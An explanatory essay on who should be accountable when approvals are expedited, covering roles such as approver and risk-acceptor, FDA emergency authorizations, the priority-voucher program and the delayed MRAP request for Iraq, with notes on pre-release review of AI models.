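# Who should be accountable for approving AI deployment under emergency or expedited procedures

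## What an expedited approval is and who does what in one

Governments forbid the sale or use of some dangerous products until an official has cleared them. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration does this for aircraft, the Food and Drug Administration for medicines and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for reactors. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this "approval regulation" and takes these agencies as models for AI. Approval is slow, partly because good evidence takes time to collect. An expedited procedure is any route to deployment that shortens, postpones or waives part of the ordinary review, usually because somebody has judged that waiting would do more harm than going ahead on thin evidence.

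In a hypothetical case, a new respiratory virus is spreading and a company has built a rapid test for it. The health agency would normally need ten months to review the test, but the health minister wants it in hospitals in ten days. She declares an emergency, which allows the agency to issue an emergency authorization, a temporary permission to use an unapproved product while a declared emergency lasts. Three agency scientists read the company's data, which covers 200 patients, hardly any of them children, when they would normally want 2,000 patients. They write a memo advising release to hospitals but not to pharmacies. These scientists are the recommenders, who assess the evidence and advise for or against deployment. The agency's director is the approver, whose decision makes deployment permissible. He signs the authorization and adds a paragraph stating that the test may miss one infection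 in ten and that he finds this tolerable while hospitals have no other test. That paragraph is a risk acceptance, a named person's formal decision that a known remaining risk is tolerable.

Four months later doctors find that the test misses one infected child in three, and a parliamentary committee summons the director. He is accountable for his decision because he must explain it to a body that can question him, judge him and impose consequences.

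Without the declaration, the memo and the paragraph, the minister might telephone somebody at the agency, who tells the company to go ahead, and a month later somebody else might give a different answer about a similar test. Accepting risk case by case like this, without published criteria or a settled decision-maker, is ad hoc risk-taking. The patients may be no worse off on the day, but the committee would struggle to work out whom to summon.

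### Four kinds of expedited procedure

The director's permission was an emergency authorization. The best-known real example is the Food and Drug Administration's emergency use authorization for medicines and tests. The test stays unapproved throughout, and the company still has to complete the ordinary review if it wants to keep selling it after the emergency. If something goes wrong, the minister can say that declaring the emergency only allowed the director to authorize the test, and the director can say that somebody else declared the emergency.

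A waiver exempts one case from one rule and leaves the rest of the ordinary procedure in place. An official grants it in writing, and EU law calls it a derogation. For example, the agency might hold the test to every ordinary requirement except the trial in children. A waiver does not require an emergency, and it can stay in force after the reason for it has passed if it has no end date. The official who grants it may also work for the organization that wants the product, as when a ministry waives its own rules for software it is about to use.

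In a shortened review with a deadline, the reviewers do most of the usual work in less time. If they miss the deadline, deployment may go ahead under a default to release but must wait under a default to hold. A US bill of November 2026, the American AI Security Act, would set a default to release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to evaluate a powerful AI model, with a possible extension of 30 more, and the developer could deploy if the government had not completed the review in time. An understaffed office that falls behind would therefore let products out under a default to release and block them under a default to hold. In either case nobody has signed a decision, which is a problem for any forum that later wants an explanation.

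When use comes before approval, a hospital runs the test on tonight's patients and files its request next week. The approver then has results from actual use, which are better evidence than a ten-day reading of the company's file. The approver is also much less free to refuse, because refusing means the hospital has been treating people based on a test it should not have had. Until the agency answers, the real approver is whoever at the hospital decided to start using the test, and the people who write the rules have to settle in advance what that person is accountable for if the agency refuses.

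### Six roles

Six jobs recur across these procedures, though a given procedure may leave some of them unfilled.

| Role | What the holder does | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring the emergency | Decides that conditions justify leaving the ordinary route | The minister |
| Recommending | Assesses the evidence and advises for or against deployment | The three scientists |
| Approving | Makes deployment permissible, and sets the conditions | The director |
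| Accepting the remaining risk | Decides formally that a known leftover risk is tolerable | The director |
| Monitoring | Checks whether results in use match the evidence | Hospital doctors and an agency unit that collects their reports |
| Revoking | Withdraws the permission | The director |

Approving the test and accepting its remaining risk are separate acts, although the director did both with one signature. When the approver and the user belong to different organizations, the user must also decide whether to accept the risk. The agency permits hospitals to use the test, but the head of a children's hospital, who knows how few children the company studied, still has to decide whether to rely on it for her own patients. If she does, she accepts a further risk on their behalf. The patients, who bear the risk, hold none of the six roles.

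The director holds three roles, and a small agency might give him every role except declaring the emergency. Having fewer people involved means fewer meetings and less doubt about whom to question afterwards. But some combinations of roles cause predictable problems. A minister who both declares the emergency and approves the product is judging whether her own hurry is justified. An approver who writes his own recommendation leaves no record of disagreement. A director who has to revoke his own approval would probably be slow to do it, because it means admitting a mistake in public.

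Monitoring is probably the easiest role to leave unfilled, but it matters more in an expedited approval than in an ordinary one, because a good part of the evidence comes from use, whereas an ordinary approval has most of it before anyone signs. If nobody is responsible for collecting that evidence, the person who can revoke the approval has nothing to act on, and a temporary permission can continue because nobody has a reason to stop it.

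### Accountability for the decision, responsibility for the work

People often use "accountable" as a compliment. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens compared the word to a dustbin full of good intentions and proposed a narrower meaning that an observer could check. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or professional body. The actor must explain and justify his conduct, the forum can question him and judge his answers, and he may face consequences.

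Each element excludes something. If the agency puts the scientists' memo on its website, that is transparency, and it helps, but no particular body has the job of reading the memo and demanding an answer. If the minister orders the director to sign, that is control, and nobody has explained anything. A hearing that could have no consequences for the director is a briefing. Bovens asks only that consequences be possible, and a ruined reputation counts as one. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because a forum can also reward, and because an ombudsman without power to punish can still get results.

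Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a mechanism. He distinguishes it from accountability as a virtue, the quality we praise in an open and conscientious official. The distinction matters for approvers because the director could be scrupulous and still work under a law that lets nobody question him.

Responsibility for a task is something else again. Each scientist is responsible for reading the data with care, and the director is accountable for the decision to release. He can share out the reading among as many people as he likes, and the decision remains his to explain. The two can also fail separately. The scientists may do flawless work, warn about children, and watch the director send the test everywhere. Or they may overlook an error in the company's figures. Then they have something to answer for to their superiors or professional peers, and the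 director still has to explain why he thought ten days of reading was enough. (Dutch makes roughly the same cut, as Bovens (2007), in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance*, points out, between *verantwoordelijkheid* and *verantwoording*.)

In a large organization, so many officials contribute in so many ways to a decision that it is hard to call any one of them morally responsible for it. Dennis Thompson (1980) named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. People usually respond by blaming the person at the top or blaming everybody, but Thompson thinks both responses distort the notion of responsibility. He would ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

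Officials can find an excuse on each of these points in an emergency, and Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rebuts the common ones. If "someone else would have signed" excused one official, it would also excuse each possible replacement, and no one would be responsible. "I had no choice" usually means that the official disliked the choices. In Thompson's example, regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they had the authority to insist on safety spending to match. Similarly, the director of the health agency may be unable to refuse the minister, but he can still restrict the test to hospitals and demand weekly reports. As for ignorance, Thompson expects an executive to know that mistakes of a certain kind were probable, even if he could not foresee the particular one. One of his illustrations is a workplace with strong incentives to finish fast,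 which is also a fair description of an expedited review.

Bovens lists four ways for a forum to assign accountability when many people contributed to an outcome. It can treat the organization itself as the actor, start with the highest official and let him question his subordinates, pick any member to answer for all, or judge each person by his own contribution. Bovens considers the last the most morally adequate, but it is laborious and can be politically explosive. The 9/11 Commission interviewed hundreds of people but declined to assign individual blame. Thompson quotes one of its co-chairs as saying later that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart".

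Thompson proposes naming independent, well-informed overseers in advance and making them responsible for how the organization is set up and for changing it when it shows defects. He concedes that this creates more hands, "but with more precisely defined responsibilities". He also notes that the people who know an organization best tend to have friends there, which makes it hard to find overseers who are both well informed and independent. In an expedited procedure, timing matters as much as independence. Somebody has to assign the six roles before the emergency, because nobody will do it carefully in the ten days.

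### The two errors

An approver can make a mistake by releasing a harmful product or withholding a useful one. Let *p* be the probability that the product is harmful, *H* the damage from releasing a harmful product, and *B* the benefit lost by withholding a useful one. Releasing has the better expected outcome when *pH* < (1 − *p*)*B*, which means *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*). If *H* is three times *B*, the approver should release only when the chance of harm is under one in four.

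An emergency raises *B*, because every week without a test means infections that a test would have caught. It also raises *H*, because the product reaches far more people at once, doctors may have no second test to check it against, and people who feel misled may refuse the next product even if it is good. If both quantities double, the threshold stays at one in four and every mistake does twice as much damage. An emergency therefore justifies a lower bar only if *B* grows faster than *H*. If *B* quadruples and *H* stays the same, the threshold rises to about 57 percent. A short review also leaves the approver less sure of *p*, which the formula doesn't show.

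Blame does not follow the formula, because people hurt by a bad test can come forward, while people a missing test would have helped often never find out. An approver who wants to avoid blame will therefore usually lean towards withholding approval. In an emergency they may lean towards granting it, because everyone can see patients queuing outside the hospital.

### Where AI starts from

Most countries have no ordinary approval process for AI that could be expedited. No general law there requires a developer to get permission before releasing a general-purpose AI model, which is a model that people can use for many different tasks. This is true even of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Unless the developer brings in outsiders, it makes the recommendation, accepts the remaining risk and monitors the result. It is also the approver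 by default, so it decides whether to release the model. For example, Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) records that OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model in September 2026 over safety concerns.

"Most countries" is a judgement from incomplete evidence. The International AI Safety Report 2026, in a passage reproduced on the blog barnoldlaw (2026), describes most risk management initiatives as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to make some practices legally required. An exact count is harder to find. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that broad inventories of AI policy often list a country's instruments without recording what duties they impose, or on whom.

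A law on AI also does not necessarily require approval before release. The EU's AI Act puts special obligations on developers of general-purpose models that carry systemic risk, but no regulator has to approve a model before release. The United States has no single comprehensive federal law on AI development or deployment, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) confirms. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with independent audits also required in Illinois. A company can meet all these duties and still decide on its own to release a model.

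China is the main exception. A service that can shape public opinion must file with the regulator and pass a security assessment before launch. IRM UK's *How China Made AI Governance Operational* (2026) reports that 868 large-model services had completed filing by April 2026. ISACA's *Navigating Global AI Governance Privacy Implications in EU and China Frameworks* describes a broader scope that covers any public-facing AI system. Either way, the Chinese regulator has a power of approval that few of its counterparts have.

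The American position is less settled than its statutes suggest. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a framework for pre-release review, in which a government or outside evaluator examines a model before the developer offers it to users. Developers would take part voluntarily, and the order gives agencies no authority to create a mandatory license (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Yet Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, and when he wrote in mid-October the administration had not published its framework. According to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, nobody can tell which agency judges whether companies have kept their commitments, or by what thresholds, yet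 the executive still has ways to stop a release. If that is right, an American developer may now need approval from officials whom no statute names as approvers.

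## Emergency authorization of medicines and tests in the United States

American law has a close counterpart to the invented case of the director and his respiratory test. Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to issue emergency use authorizations for unapproved medicines, vaccines and tests, and for new uses of approved products. It divides the six roles among several offices. The COVID-19 pandemic tested most of those offices within a year, and some performed much better than others.

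### Section 564, step by step

Before the FDA can authorize a product for emergency use, a cabinet member has to determine that there is a threat. FDA's *Authorization of Emergency Use of Certain Medical Devices During COVID–19; Availability* (2026) lists four possible grounds. The Secretary of Homeland Security can determine that the country faces a heightened risk of attack with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent, or identify a "material threat" from such an agent. The Secretary of Defense can determine that American forces face a similar risk. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can determine that a public health emergency affects national security or the health of Americans living abroad.

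A "significant potential" for a public health emergency is enough to allow emergency authorizations, even if nobody is ill yet. In August 2025, the Health Secretary found that the New World screwworm, a parasite of animals, posed such a potential, which allowed emergency authorizations for animal drugs, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization*.

The Health Secretary then has to declare that circumstances justify emergency authorization, usually for a class of product such as diagnostic tests. When the threat is military, he has 45 days from the Defense Secretary's determination to decide whether to declare. In 2018 the Defense Department made its determination about battlefield bleeding on June 7, the Health Secretary made the declaration on July 9, and the FDA authorized a freeze-dried plasma the same day. The gap was longer in 2026, when a determination about firearms, explosives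 and other agents of combat took effect on July 15 and the declaration on August 31, according to the Health Secretary's department (HHS, 2026). This declaration and the better-known "public health emergency" fall under different statutes, and neither depends on the other.

Once the declaration is in force, the FDA has to reach three findings about each product. The agent must be capable of causing a serious or life-threatening disease. It must be reasonable to believe, on the totality of the scientific evidence, that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. And there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. (For some military threats the Secretary of Defense must also have made the request.)

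The "may be effective" standard is much lower than the standard for ordinary drug approval, which requires substantial evidence that a drug works. Section 564 requires data from well-controlled trials only "if available". Authorizing a product after comparing its benefits and risks effectively means accepting the risks, including dangers that nobody has measured yet.

The FDA must also consult the heads of the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), as well as the assistant secretary in charge of emergency preparedness at the Department of Health and Human Services. This duty applies only "to the extent feasible and appropriate", so it is weakest when time is short.

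The statute gives the Health Secretary the power both to declare the emergency and to approve products. According to a footnote in the FDA's notice, the Secretary has delegated approval to the FDA Commissioner. This separates the two roles, but because the delegation is an administrative act, a later secretary could presumably revoke it. In 2020 the FDA's chief scientist signed the authorizations instead of the Commissioner.

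Each authorization comes with conditions, which typically limit who may use the product and on whom, and require fact sheets for health workers and patients. The holder usually has to report bad outcomes to the FDA, so the party that profits from the product monitors it and the agency reads the reports. A separate declaration can protect makers from most lawsuits.

The FDA can revoke the authorization of a single product, and the Health Secretary can end the declaration that a whole class of authorizations depends on.

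| Step under section 564 | Who takes it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Determining the threat | Secretary of Homeland Security, Defense or Health | Declaring the emergency |
| Declaring that it justifies emergency authorization | Health Secretary | Declaring the emergency |
| Assessing the evidence | FDA reviewers, with advice from three health officials where feasible | Recommending |
| Finding that the criteria hold, and setting conditions | FDA Commissioner, by delegation from the Health Secretary | Approving |
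| Finding that benefits outweigh risks | The same official, in the same letter | Accepting the remaining risk |
| Reporting and reading results from use | The product's holder and the FDA | Monitoring |
| Withdrawing one product | FDA | Revoking |
| Ending the declaration | Health Secretary | Revoking, for a whole class |

The FDA must publish each authorization, termination and revocation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with its reasons, but publication can come very late. The January 2026 notice includes a combined COVID-19 and flu test that the FDA authorized on June 10, 2024 and left out of its previous compilation, so the reasons appeared in the Register nineteen months after the decision. Publication also provides only transparency, not accountability, in Bovens's terms. The statute commits these decisions to the agency's discretion, which leaves the courts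 little to review. The remaining forum is Congress, which can summon the commissioner and the secretary but has many other responsibilities.

### How an emergency ends

On June 29, 2026, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. determined that circumstances no longer justified the emergency use of COVID-19 tests, respirators and other medical devices. The FDA announced that the three declarations allowing this use would end on December 26, 2026. Rural Health Information Hub's *Termination of Declaration Authorizing Emergency Use of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) reports that a fourth declaration, for drugs and biological products such as vaccines, ends on June 29, 2027. Device makers therefore have 180 days, and drug makers twelve months, to obtain ordinary approval or leave the market.

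The declaration for tests took effect on February 4, 2020, so it will have lasted almost seven years. The separate public health emergency ended in 2023, but the FDA said then that its authorizations would continue. In March 2023, the Health Secretary had amended the original determination to cover a "significant potential" for an emergency as well as an actual one. A virus that is still circulating easily meets that standard. The FDA was still authorizing new COVID-19 tests in 2025.

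Some emergency measures are much older than those for COVID-19. A 2013 declaration still supports the authorization of the CDC's test for MERS, a coronavirus that most Americans will never encounter, and the FDA reissued that authorization in 2024. The FDA also still lists a 2011 authorization for distributing the antibiotic doxycycline after an anthrax attack, but says that later measures have replaced it and that the agency will terminate it.

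Section 564 does not require the Health Secretary to renew an emergency declaration after a year or two, so a declaration can stay in force after the officials who made it have left, without anyone having to defend it. This doesn't prove that the products are bad, and it may be sensible to keep a MERS test ready in case a traveler arrives with a fever. If declarations had a fixed expiry date, they would end unless a named official decided to renew them.

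### Hydroxychloroquine

In March 2020 President Trump was promoting hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, as a treatment for COVID-19, based on laboratory results and a few small reports on patients that lacked a proper comparison group. The Health Secretary's declaration for drugs took effect on March 27. Within days the FDA had authorized hydroxychloroquine and its relative chloroquine for hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial.

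The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, the Health Department's office for developing and buying emergency medicines, requested the authorization so that the government could distribute tablets that manufacturers had donated to the national stockpile. The FDA's chief scientist signed the letter granting it. Both offices were under the Health Secretary, who had declared the emergency, and the President was recommending the drug on television at the time.

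The director of the requesting office later filed a whistleblower complaint. He alleged that department leaders had pressed for far wider access to the drug, and that restricting it to hospital patients was a compromise he and his colleagues had argued for. If he was right, the official record names him as the applicant even though he thought the application was a bad idea, and a congressional committee relying on that record would have begun its inquiry with the wrong person.

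The evidence was thin, but it is hard to show that it fell short of the statute, which requires results from controlled trials only if they are available, and none were. An approver inclined to read the statute that way could find that a laboratory result and optimism among some doctors made it reasonable to believe that a drug *may* work. The restriction to hospitals protected patients more than the criteria did, since doctors there could at least monitor them for heart rhythm disturbances, a known side effect.

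Less than three months later, the FDA revoked the authorization. The office that had requested it, by then under a new head, had also asked for the withdrawal. A large randomized trial in Britain had found that the drug did not reduce deaths among hospital patients, and the FDA had reports of heart problems. The trial's clear result and the applicant's change of position made it unusually easy for the approver to defend reversing his own decision, which he might otherwise have been slow to do. The American authorization contributed little to the evidence, because patients who received stockpile tablets were outside any trial and so provided no fair comparison. Without the British trial, the FDA would have been left debating case reports.

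### The Pfizer vaccine

Pfizer requested emergency authorization for its COVID-19 vaccine in November 2020, based on a trial of more than 40,000 volunteers in which the vaccine prevented about 95 percent of symptomatic cases. It was still uncertain how long protection would last and whether rare side effects would appear later.

FDA career staff had dealt with part of that uncertainty before they saw any results. In early autumn they drafted guidance that asked makers to follow their volunteers for a median of two months after the last dose. The White House held the guidance back, but allowed its release after the FDA published the same standard in its briefing papers for an advisory meeting. The two-month standard made it practically impossible for any company to file before the presidential election, which explains much of the resistance. The reviewers also reanalyzed the data on individual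 patients instead of relying on the company's summary.

A committee of outside scientists then discussed the application in a public meeting streamed online, and a large majority voted in favor. Some of those who voted against objected to including sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds, on whom there was little data. The committee's votes do not bind the FDA, which authorized the vaccine from the age of sixteen the day after the meeting. But the meeting did force the FDA and the company to publish their analyses before the decision, and it put the objections on record with names attached. The FDA held no such meeting for hydroxychloroquine, where public discussion by pharmacologists would have made things harder for those who wanted the drug.

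Newspapers reported that on the day of the authorization the White House chief of staff told the FDA commissioner to finish by nightfall or prepare to resign. The commissioner said this account of the conversation was untrue and that the White House had encouraged the agency to keep working fast. The FDA authorized the vaccine that night. If the reports were right, the threat sped up the authorization by a few hours but made a well-founded decision look forced. I think the hours saved were not worth that, because millions of nervous people had to choose to take the vaccine.

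The pressure mattered less here than in the spring because the career staff had publicly set their standard months earlier. A commissioner who waived it at the last minute would have had to explain the decision to scientists who knew exactly what the standard required.

Britain's medicines regulator granted a temporary authorization in early December, a little over a week before the FDA. It had been reading Pfizer's data in batches as they arrived, a method known as rolling review, and took advice from an independent expert commission that met in private. Under British law, the licensing power belongs to ministers, and the regulator exercises it on their behalf.

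The European Union took nearly three weeks longer than Britain to approve the vaccine. In the EU, the European Medicines Agency assesses a medicine and makes a recommendation to the European Commission, which decides whether to approve it. The EU chose a conditional marketing authorization over a temporary emergency permit. A conditional authorization is a form of ordinary approval that requires the manufacturer to supply more data. Under public pressure from governments, the agency moved its decisive meeting forward by about a week, and the Commission approved the vaccine on the day of the recommendation.

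The European Commission has the legal power to approve, so it should answer for the decision. But it signed the same day, so it was hardly making a separate judgment, and the people who did the judging only recommended approval. The arrangement still makes political interference harder, because a national leader would have had to pressure an agency committee of experts from every member state rather than one commissioner.

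Britain's faster timetable does not show that its procedure was better. All three regulators had essentially the same trial to review and reached the same answer, so we can't tell from this episode which procedure would have caught a bad vaccine. The American open meeting and full reanalysis added roughly a week, at a time when the disease was killing thousands of Americans a day, though the shortage of doses would have limited the benefit of authorizing the vaccine a week earlier.

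### Laboratory tests in February 2020

Hospital and university laboratories often build diagnostic tests for their own patients, and for years the FDA had let them do so without asking permission. The declaration of February 4, 2020, was supposed to speed up COVID-19 testing, but once it was in place, the FDA expected these laboratories to obtain an emergency authorization before using their own tests for the virus on patients.

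The first test the FDA authorized was the CDC's. The kits that the CDC sent to state and local laboratories had a faulty component, and most of those laboratories could not use them for much of February. During that time, university laboratories that had developed their own tests could not offer them to patients without going through the FDA.

At the end of the month the FDA changed its policy. A laboratory certified for complex testing could start using its own test as soon as it had checked the test's accuracy and notified the agency, and could request authorization afterwards. Laboratories could now decide when to begin testing, though the FDA could still stop them.

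Nobody decided that the country should depend on one test. The Health Secretary issued a standard declaration, FDA staff reviewed the requests they received, and the CDC was trying to repair its test kit. Each could give a fair account of their own part. But the CDC and the FDA both report to the Health Secretary, so he was the one official with authority over the whole arrangement. Thompson's idea of making somebody responsible for an organization's design fits this case better than a search for the person who made the mistake.

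The FDA seems to have learned from it, replacing an improvised exception with a published procedure. When mpox spread in 2022, the agency had a policy for laboratory-developed tests ready. That October, it published lists of laboratories that had notified it of their tests, and warned that it had not reviewed how those laboratories had checked the tests' accuracy.

### The national priority vouchers

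Section 564 is an imperfect statute, but anyone can read it to see who is supposed to decide. There is no such statute for the FDA's national priority vouchers, which Marty Makary, then the commissioner, introduced as a pilot program in June 2025. A voucher promises a drug's maker a quick decision on ordinary, full approval. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* gives a target of one to two months, compared with six months or more under the agency's other fast programs.

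A drug can qualify for a national priority voucher without any emergency. It must serve one of five national priorities, which include affordability and domestic manufacturing as well as medical need. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that wants the program closed, objects in its comment *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026) that the FDA has historically judged drugs on safety and efficacy and has conceded that it has no authority over prices. By the group's count, 10 of the first 22 vouchers went to drugs from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. It found no public reason for 13 of the 22. The staff guide with selection criteria appeared in January 2026, after the FDA had already chosen 18 of the drugs.

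In April 2026 the president ordered the FDA to give vouchers to psychedelic drugs that met the voucher program's criteria, and six days later the agency awarded three. The three drugs already had an FDA designation for promising treatments. Still, the case shows how easily a president can influence which drugs get priority.

A sound process for selecting drugs would still leave open who approves them. The FDA's staff guide, *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Review Council* (2026), describes a council of senior officials. The commissioner chairs it but does not vote on whether a drug deserves approval. The other members are his principal deputy, the chief medical officer and that officer's deputy, the directors of the centers for drugs and for biological products, two advisers to the commissioner, and one or more subject experts, such as the head of a review division.

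The ordinary review team studies the application and presents a preliminary recommendation to the council one or two weeks before the target date. The council votes by simple majority on the parts of the application that the team has put before it, then sends a recommendation to the director of the relevant center. The director considers both views, uses "independent discretion" and writes a final recommendation with reasons, whether or not the council agrees. The director can also vote in the council and break its ties, even though the council's recommendation is addressed to the director.

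The record-keeping is decent for an internal manual. Minutes include attendees' names and the result of the vote, and the FDA publishes the council's materials if it approves the drug. The guide does not commit the agency to publishing them after a refusal.

However, the guide does not name the official who approves an application. Three bodies make recommendations, and after the center director's recommendation the application goes through "normal administrative procedures", which include preparing the letter that announces the decision. FDA's *FAQs* address who decides only in general terms, stating that the council's advice is non-binding and that decisions "remain within the FDA Centers".

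FDA employees gave a different account. *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported three days after the guide took effect that senior officials were still unsure who had the legal authority to sign approvals. The article relies on seven current or recently departed staff members. Normally, the head of one of the FDA's drug offices, who has worked with the reviewers, approves a drug. Several of them said that in the voucher program, senior leaders under Vinay Prasad, the chief medical officer, decided approvals by vote, and the staff reviewers had no vote.

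George Tidmarsh, then director of the drug center, declined to sign off on approvals under the program because of doubts about its legality, according to Perrone's sources. He left the agency in November 2025 over unrelated matters. Sara Brenner, the principal deputy commissioner, was then due to take over the responsibility but also declined after looking into the legal implications. Mallika Mundkur, the deputy chief medical officer, took on the responsibility instead.

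Under the staff guide, the deputy chief medical officer's office chooses the drugs that receive vouchers, signs the memo explaining each choice, sets the length and format of the council's meeting, sits on the council, and decides whether a review team may have more time. If Perrone's sources were right about the signature, one official both promised a fast review and certified its result. She also worked under Prasad, who led the committee. This is hard to reconcile with the FDA's public position that approval stays with the centers. The most likely explanation is that practice changed over the winter, but only the signed approval letters could confirm it.

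The two refusals are the most useful evidence in the episode. Whoever signs a drug approval certifies that the medicine meets the legal standard, and may face an investigation or a lawsuit if it turns out to be unsafe. Two senior officials facing that prospect checked the law, were troubled by what they found, and refused to sign. A committee vote would not have produced the same hesitation, since no single member would have had to attach her name. Personal accountability produced a warning, but nothing in the procedure required anyone to respond to it, and the agency could carry on until it found someone willing to sign.

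People disagree about whether the doubts were well founded. Tidmarsh told the New York Times, as quoted in Newsday, that the effort would "basically change the entire paradigm of the legal underpinnings of drug approvals". The consumer group Public Citizen, in *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* (2026), objects that Congress never authorized the program, unlike the FDA's older fast programs. Dan Troy, the FDA's chief lawyer under President George W. Bush, told Perrone that federal law gives the commissioner broad discretion over how to organize reviews, but that a later administration could wipe the program out in a moment. Both views can be true, because a commissioner may be free to change who reviews applications but not to transfer the legal authority to approve them to a committee.

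The pressure on reviewers is better documented than the law. Eli Lilly wanted the FDA to finish its initial check of an obesity pill application in one week instead of the usual period of up to 60 days, and the two sides settled on two weeks. One person involved told Perrone that data on the drug's chemistry appeared to be missing, and that a senior official told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. This is an example of ad hoc risk-taking in an agency with thousands of pages of rules. A Health Department spokesman declined to discuss Lilly's case and said that reviewers could adjust timelines as needed.

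Approvals have also taken longer than advertised. CSPI found an average of 102 days between the announcement of a voucher and approval for the first seven drugs. Companies can receive a voucher at any stage, however, and one cancer drug won approval three days after the FDA announced its voucher because its review was nearly over. Without that drug, the average is 119 days. Companies probably spent some of that time finishing their applications, so neither average measures how long reviewers took.

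The FDA has since asked companies to submit manufacturing data and draft labels at least 60 days before the complete application. If those 60 days are included, the promised one to two months becomes three to four, plus a shortened check for completeness. This seems a sensible retreat, but it also moves much of the work into a period that the one-to-two-month figure leaves out.

In January 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had delayed two reviews in the voucher program, partly over safety concerns that included a patient's death. CSPI cites press reports that the dermatology division had to work exclusively on one voucher drug, bitopertin, and then asked for more time.

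Makary resigned in May 2026. A Health Department spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the voucher program would keep its name and direction (*Makary's FDA reforms 'continue to move forward' despite leadership turmoil*). By November, Reuters had reported, citing six anonymous sources, that the FDA had quietly shelved it (summarized in BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*). Companies could still apply, but their applications did not advance. The agency had awarded no vouchers since Makary left, and the council had "gone dormant". Twelve of the 22 drugs had won approval, five of them after his departure, and the two most recent had not gone before the council.

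The FDA told BioSpace that work under the pilot was ongoing and that career staff were still evaluating the drugs that held vouchers. The two accounts are fairly consistent if the agency stopped admitting drugs and went back to using ordinary reviewers for those already admitted. The agency did not have to ask Congress before starting the program, and because it has published no decision to close it, nobody has had to give reasons for ending it. Companies with a voucher and a pending application have to guess what the voucher is worth.

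On November 30, 2026, the administration named Brenner acting commissioner. According to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*, she was one of a small group of leaders who had overseen the voucher program. If Perrone's sources were right, she was also one of the two officials who would not sign the program's approvals.

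## Armored vehicles for Iraq and the Pentagon's urgent requests

In 2005, an urgent request from Iraq for safer vehicles for American troops lapsed without anyone refusing it. A drug company whose application sat unanswered at the FDA would complain until somebody dealt with it, but troops have no such standing with the military that buys their equipment. Two years later, the Secretary of Defense made the same vehicles the Pentagon's top purchasing priority, and more than 9,000 arrived within about a year.

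The vehicles were mine-resistant and ambush-protected (MRAPs), with V-shaped armored hulls that deflect blasts from below. The Humvee, the light truck that most patrols used, has a flat bottom and sits close to the ground. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008), marines were four to five times less likely to be killed or injured in an MRAP than in a Humvee with factory-fitted armor. Rhodesia and South Africa had developed the MRAP design decades earlier. After the U.S. intervention in Somalia, a 1994 Army report described the Humvee, even with a protection kit, as a death trap if it hit an antitank mine.

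### A request that nobody refused

On February 17, 2005, Brigadier General Dennis Hejlik, deputy commander of the marines in western Iraq, signed a request for 1,169 MRAPs. He used a form called an urgent universal need statement, which lets field commanders bypass the ordinary purchasing process. He marked the request as top priority and described the need as immediate.

| Step | Who takes it | What happened to Hejlik's request |
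|---|---|---|
| Endorsing | Marine Corps Forces Pacific, his higher headquarters | Its deputy commander approved by e-mail |
| Recommending | A working group at the Combat Development Command in Virginia | It wrote an options paper but never proposed a course of action |
| Approving | The Marine Corps Requirements Oversight Council, chaired by the service's second-ranking general | It heard three progress briefings and had nothing to vote on |
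| Finding money | The deputy commandant for programs and resources | Nobody asked him |
| Buying | Marine Corps Systems Command | It drew up a plan and later dropped it |

Working from a draft of the request, Systems Command surveyed the industry in December 2004, found nine possible suppliers, and planned to have the first vehicles in the field by March 2006. The Marines had already bought a few vehicles of this type. A December 2003 request for 27 of them, for engineers who clear bombs, was approved within a month, and the first went to Iraq in October 2004.

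At the end of March 2005, the working group sent its options paper to Lieutenant General James Mattis, who ran the Combat Development Command. Members later gave investigators three versions and could not remember which one they had sent. The latest version recommended immediately buying a limited number of MRAPs. Mattis said he had told the staff to keep working on a solution and did not know why no proposal reached the council.

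In June the head of the Marine Corps, General Michael Hagee, ordered that armored Humvees replace all other Humvees in Iraq. The choice was defensible because Congress had just provided $216.8 million for armored Humvees, the factory was already running, and most bombs at the time struck vehicles from the side. The general in charge of logistics relayed the order by e-mail and called the armored Humvee the best vehicle available. The commander of Marine Corps Forces Pacific replied to all recipients that the troops needed MRAPs as well.

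Hagee told investigators that he had never meant to stop the MRAP request, but the staff stopped work on it. On August 8 the working group told the council that the request was proceeding without problems and that Systems Command was developing a solution, but Systems Command was waiting for the council to approve one. The tracking database has no entries from late March 2005 until November 7, 2006, when a computer specialist closed the file. Staff at the Combat Development Command believed that the Pacific headquarters had downgraded the request, but that headquarters had no record of doing so and doubted that it had the power.

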